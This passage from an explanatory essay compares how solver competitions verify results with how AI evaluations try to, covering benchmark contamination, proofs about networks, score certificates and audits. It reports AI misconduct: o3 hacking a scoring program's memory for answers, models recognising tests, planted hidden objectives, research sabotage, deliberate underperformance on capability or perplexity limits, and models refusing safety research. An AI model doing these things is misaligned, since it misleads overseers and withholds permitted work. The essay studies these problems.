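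OpenAI itself distinguishes results that have a Lean proof from those that don't. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from one of the company's unreleased models, marks the formalized ones and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

### Programs that pass their tests

Most coding benchmarks run the submitted program on a set of tests. Green and colleagues cite research in which AI agents exploited the test software or replaced a complete search with an approximation. The approximation returned wrong answers in the right format.

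The evaluation organisation METR measured how often AI models cheat on tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in which it could see the scoring code. It cheated in below 1% of runs on another set of tasks, where it usually couldn't see that code. When one RE-Bench task required a faster program, o3 submitted one that searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer and returned it.

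Checking the answer would not have caught this, because the answer was correct. The defence is isolation. The SAT Competition runs each solver separately from the program that checks it, and Comparator's sandbox has the same purpose. Two kinds of stronger evidence address wrong answers that pass the tests.

One such claim is that a program gives the right answer for every input. lean-eval includes a problem of this kind from competitive programming, in which the program receives a list of numbers and must calculate the fewest changes needed to turn it into a list with a single peak. The entrant must prove that the program's number of changes is always enough and that a smaller number never is. A proof is needed because ordinary tests could cover only a few of the possible lists.

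The alternative to proving a program correct is to have it output a certificate with each answer, as SAT solvers do. A route planner could output its route along with a lower bound on the distance to every place on the map, and a short program could use these to confirm that no route is shorter. It would then not matter how messy the planner's code was. Certifying each answer usually takes less work than proving the code correct. Fully verified code can also be much slower, and the verified solver IsaSAT came last in its competition in 2024.

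Both kinds of evidence need a precise description of the right answer. For sorting a list or planning a route, that takes a few lines. But many coding benchmarks ask an agent to fix a bug in a large program, and often the only description of the correct behaviour is a user's complaint and the tests developers wrote afterwards. Writing a full specification could take longer than fixing the bug, and the specification could contain errors, as the statements in the Lean benchmarks did.

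### Tuning rules and closed systems

The SAT Competition's organisers receive each solver before the deadline and run it on their own machines, so the solver can't learn from the test or send the problems to anyone. For many AI benchmarks, the organisers instead send their questions over the internet to a company's computers, where a system trained on most public text answers them. Some of the rules against tuning remain more effective than others under this arrangement.

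Fresh problems still work as a test, at least the first time they are used. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Several families of AI models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. The strongest models did about equally well on both. But once organisers have sent a new question to a company's servers, they have to trust the company's assurance that nobody will train on it.

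This also weakens late release, which works at CASC because no entrant can change its prover once the contest has started. AI benchmarks use private test sets instead. ProofBench, a benchmark of Lean proofs by the company Vals AI, ranks AI models on 100 private problems, as Epoch AI explains. A private set usually stays in use as companies release new models, and every test of a closed system reveals the questions again. Outsiders also can't audit the secret statements, so they have to trust that the experts who vetted the statements made no mistakes like those Ammanamanchi and colleagues found.

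Contributed problems carry over fairly well. Anyone can propose one to lean-eval, and reviewers decide whether to accept it. But selecting problems for difficulty can introduce bias. The organisers usually dropped a problem if Aristotle could solve it with a single query, and they admit that this puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard. The SAT Competition judges difficulty with MiniSat, an old solver that no longer competes for first place.

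A random seed still keeps organisers from favouring anyone, but it does little against tuning if the whole pool of problems is public, because an AI model trained on the entire pool has seen every problem that could be selected. Randomness helps more when it is used to generate the problems, for instance by changing their numbers, although a model can still learn the pattern.

Disclosure largely fails for closed systems. The SAT Competition can require source code, and CASC can require a description of the tuning, but companies that sell access to AI models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it included the benchmark. lean-eval can ask only for the system's name and the proof. By default, it publishes accepted proofs after two months. Others can then study them, but later systems can also train on them, and comparator would accept a copied proof just as it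 would an original one.

Developers can easily evade limits on the number of entries if they can test versions in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous chatbots. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to publish. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

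Repeated attempts do less harm when every success needs a certificate. LeanEval lets each entrant have four submissions in progress at once. An entrant who keeps trying may eventually solve a problem, but only by submitting a valid proof. The number of attempts matters mainly to people who want to use the system, because a prover that succeeds once in a thousand tries may cost far more to run than its leaderboard rank suggests.

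## What can AI safety evaluations borrow when harmlessness cannot be proved?

An AI system that proves a theorem can supply the proof, but a developer who claims that an AI model will never explain how to make a nerve agent has nothing comparable to supply. A single transcript in which the model does explain it refutes the claim, just as a satisfying assignment refutes a claim that a formula is unsatisfiable. To establish the developer's claim, someone would have to cover every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs that are 1,000 fragments long.

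Tests can only sample the requests a model might receive. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer, the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. A model that answers a million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times daily. Even this limit holds only if the test requests resemble those users will send, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards don't pick their requests at random.

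A SAT refutation also covers an enormous number of cases, but it can be much shorter than a list of them. Some claims about neural networks have short proofs too, but probably not all of them do. The networks in VNN-COMP's SAT ReLU benchmark encode logical formulas, so if every true claim about such networks had a short proof, every unsatisfiable formula would have one too, and NP would equal coNP. This argument applies only to the worst case. A particular network may be much easier to verify, just as many industrial formulas are easier for SAT solvers.

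### Where the comparison with solvers breaks down

"Harmful" has no agreed definition, whereas everyone agrees on what it means for an assignment to satisfy a clause. An explanation of how a toxin works may be textbook biology or the missing step in a plan to hurt people, depending on who asks and what they already know. So even a certificate of failure is less clear-cut for an AI model than for a solver. People have to agree that the output is harmful, and someone has to confirm that the model really produced it. Rerunning the model may not settle this, because a language model's output is partly random.

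An AI agent's inputs are also hard to specify, because it reads web pages, runs programs and exchanges messages with other agents, and its actions change what it sees next. A formal claim about its behaviour would have to describe all of this in a language that a checker can read. SAT solvers can write their proofs in DRAT and mathematicians can write theirs in Lean, but nobody has a formal definition of "does not deceive its users". Proof is more realistic for the ordinary software around a model, for instance to show that a filter blocks every network connection that isn't on a list.

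AI models may also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward its answer. Six days later, the company added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A SAT solver could in principle recognise a competition formula too, but its refutation would still have to pass the checker. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, evaluators have no comparable proof to check.

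### Proofs about small networks

Researchers have proved facts about how a few very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, behave. The transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) had a single layer and one task, outputting the largest number in a short list.

Running such a network on every list would prove how accurate it is, but with four numbers from 0 to 63 that takes about 17 million runs, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on an explanation of how the network works. If the network gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can calculate the most that the other numbers could interfere. Where this is too little to change the output, the proof can cover many lists at once. The result is a guaranteed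 minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A better explanation gives a higher bound or a shorter proof.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it, but they also found a serious obstacle. An explanation treats part of the network as noise, and a proof has to assume the worst about this noise at every step. These worst cases add up, even if the errors mostly cancel out in practice. They could not shorten the proof much for the part of the network that determines what gets copied. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical rather than worst cases.

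The experiment used networks without several components that ordinary transformers have, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a commercial language model. The guarantee is also unsuitable for many safety claims, because a proof of 99% accuracy allows one wrong answer in a hundred, and even one nerve agent recipe would be unacceptable. *Evaluating Explanations* cites later uses of the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), but presents compact proofs as useful mainly for grading explanations.

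VNN-COMP's verification tools take on much larger networks, but they ask narrower questions. These are some of the 2026 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe:

| Benchmark | Parameters in its largest network | Input numbers that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| Image generators | 68 million | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 |
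| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |

These are the sizes of the networks in the test, and a tool may fail to settle a question about them. The 138-million-parameter network had only 18 problems, and in the easiest only one pixel may change. The image generators are large but have just five inputs. The designers cut the vision transformers to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. By comparison, large language models have billions of parameters.

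The property is also weak. For the vision transformers, a tool has to show that changing each colour value by at most one brightness level cannot change how the network classifies a picture. Both networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so verification shows that an answer is stable, but not that the network classifies well in general. Language has no obvious equivalent of "one brightness level", because a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. The sentence classifier avoids this problem by taking 30 numbers as input instead of words.

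The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, shows why certificates would be useful here. Its developers had Claude write it over two months, and its "verified" answers come without proofs. Two other tools offer a statistical method for larger networks, but that method gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Certifying the score instead of the behaviour

A more modest goal is to certify that a particular model got the score its developer reports. Fortune (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The first versions listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and one from about three hours later listed 2%. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, and four other measures also changed. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. That may be true, but readers could not check either set of numbers.

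With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could convince an auditor that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret data that went into it, and the auditor wouldn't have to repeat the calculation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out a scheme in which the auditor sees the network's architecture, the test sequences, the claimed score and a commitment to the weights. The commitment fixes the weights so that the developer can't swap them later, but it doesn't reveal them. The proof shows that the committed weights produce the claimed score on those sequences.

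*Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a smaller tool, zk-nlp-scoring, for vendors of closed models. The tool calculates standard text-comparison scores inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the auditor learns the score without seeing the model's answers. By itself, this proves only that the vendor calculated the score correctly, since the answers could have come from a different model or from a person.

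Proofs that cover the network's own calculations take a long time to produce. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a test with 1,000 questions could take about ten days, even if each question required only one proof.

Attested hardware is much faster because the model runs almost normally. A special processor computes a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded onto it, then signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can check the signature to learn what ran, but has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. In 2018, researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow.

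Neither method can settle whether the score means what readers think it means. A certified result leaves open:

- whether the developer trained the model on the test questions
- whether better prompts or tools would have led to a higher score
- whether customers get the same model
- how many other runs the developer kept to itself

To address the first problem, the developer could commit to the weights before the organisers draw the questions, much as SMT-COMP's teams submit their solvers before anyone knows the random seed. To address the last, the developer would have to register every run in advance. The other two problems require an evaluator with access to the model.

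### Testing evaluators on planted flaws

If nobody can prove that a model is harmless, it helps to know how good its examiners are at finding harm. CASC's organisers test provers on false theorems, and ProoVer's organisers tested proof checkers on corrupted proofs. AI researchers can similarly build a flaw into a model and ask others to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as higher marks for recipes containing chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all uncovered the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find it. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that an evaluator's access matters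 a great deal. The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the planted objective had left traces in the training data that a team could search for.

Other tests use research code with planted flaws. PulseAugur's *AI safety research faces sabotage risk as auditors fail to detect flaws*, an AI-written summary, describes a benchmark of nine machine-learning codebases, each with sabotaged versions that lead to misleading results. Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly detected the sabotage with 77% accuracy and repaired it in 42% of cases. If developers want AI systems to do safety research, an auditor would have to catch this kind of sabotage.

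Testing auditors on planted flaws helps readers interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose an audit team has found eight of ten planted flaws. If it then examines a new model with one real flaw of similar difficulty, it will miss that flaw about one time in five. Without the planted flaws, nobody would know whether the miss rate was one in five or nine in ten. The estimate is less reliable if the real flaw is harder to find than the planted ones, which it may be. People can plant only flaws they have thought of, and a model that had learned to hide something might hide it better than its examiners would.

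In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the research. A refusal is a little like a solver's UNKNOWN, since it doesn't reveal what the model would have done if it had accepted the task.

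Planted errors can also expose weaknesses in the process around an evaluation. Philipp planted defects in his own system of AI agents, which writes verified proof checkers. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools meant to keep the agents to the rules let defects through in six places, which he then fixed and retested. AI evaluations depend heavily on similar tools, such as sandboxes, monitoring software and logs, and evaluators can plant defects in them without defining "harmless".

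Two of Philipp's other rules would transfer to safety evaluations. An agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count until a separate agent has repeated every check from a clean start. Each program comes with a "trust manifest" that lists everything a user still has to take on trust, and a tool rejects the program if its proofs contain a shortcut that the manifest doesn't mention. A safety report could include a similar list even without proofs. The list might include, for example, the assumptions that the model didn't recognise the tests and that the company's logs are complete.

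### Judges without an answer key

A test of AI judges can rely on a known answer when a flaw has been planted, but it has to use expert opinion when they judge the quality of a plan for safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a test of this second kind, built from proposals for AI safety research that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

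At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements they held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the text. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

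The highest-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Almost all models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

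The human figure comes from pairs selected because researchers felt strongly about them, so people would probably agree less on a typical pair. Most comparisons of this kind may have no correct answer. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one sticks to it.

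A larger test could at least reduce the statistical noise. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the VNN-COMP benchmark of the same name, contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. With that many cases, the margin of error would shrink from about ten points to three. The labels are also opinions, since they come from peer reviewers' soundness scores, although Ho and colleagues checked the proposals against the original papers.

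AI systems do much better at safety research when they can measure success, as they can in SAT solving. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures in other models. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen. A company that relies on AI judges for safety work where success can't be measured has little evidence that they judge well.

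### When developers want a low score

Everyone who enters a solver in a competition wants a high score, so the organisers only have to guard against scores that are too high. Many safety tests lack this advantage. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a computer network, the developer may prefer a low score because a high one could delay the product.

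In a test of dangerous capabilities, a certificate can prove only the bad result. If a model breaks into a test network, anyone can inspect the record and confirm that it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have held back, or the developer may have given it poor instructions and too little time. The SAT Competition penalizes a solver that prints UNKNOWN, whereas failure is the best available result in a dangerous-capability test, and a model can fail without any effort.

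A proposal to slow AI development shows the difficulty. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the number. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Under such a limit, a developer that wanted to continue would have a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it is.

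Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A very capable model could assign the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on any text containing a Z would then be infinite, so it would stay within every limit. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm this score because it was calculated correctly. To catch subtler versions, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would remain unclear, such as when a company changes how it splits text into fragments. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it.

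In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the time to find better ways to train models.

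Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as at the frontier. If the same held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

OpenAI is also working on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigor of those in older industries will be hard because new capabilities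 bring new complications. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release.

Like a proof in the SAT Competition, a safety case is evidence that the developer must supply before getting credit. No program can check a safety case, so reviewers have to judge whether its argument holds, as CASC's panel does with unusual proofs. But with a safety case, the developer both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough. Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a convincing safety case easier to game than a limit on perplexity, because perplexity is at least a concrete number.

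Disqualification would also have different effects in AI safety evaluations. The SAT Competition can disqualify a solver for one bad proof because the developer loses only a ranking and can return the next year. For an AI company, the equivalent would be halting a training run or a product. If outside tests are voluntary, a company that expects to fail can skip them, as SobolBox skipped VNN-COMP's benchmark with planted counterexamples. Severe penalties for reported failures may also discourage a company from looking for them. SMT-COMP limited its error penalty for a similar reason. Harsh penalties work better if refusing a test counts as failing it, but a government or large customers would have to insist on the test.

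The organisers of solver competitions choose the problems and run the solvers themselves, and no entrant can dismiss them. AI companies have more control over their evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) will work on its premises to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The agreements include procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which competition rules must also cover.

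Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. The restrictions matter because, in Marks and colleagues' experiment, the team that could only query the model was the one that missed the flaw. An evaluator with too little access is likely to find less, and a developer that hopes for a clean report has no commercial reason to grant more access.
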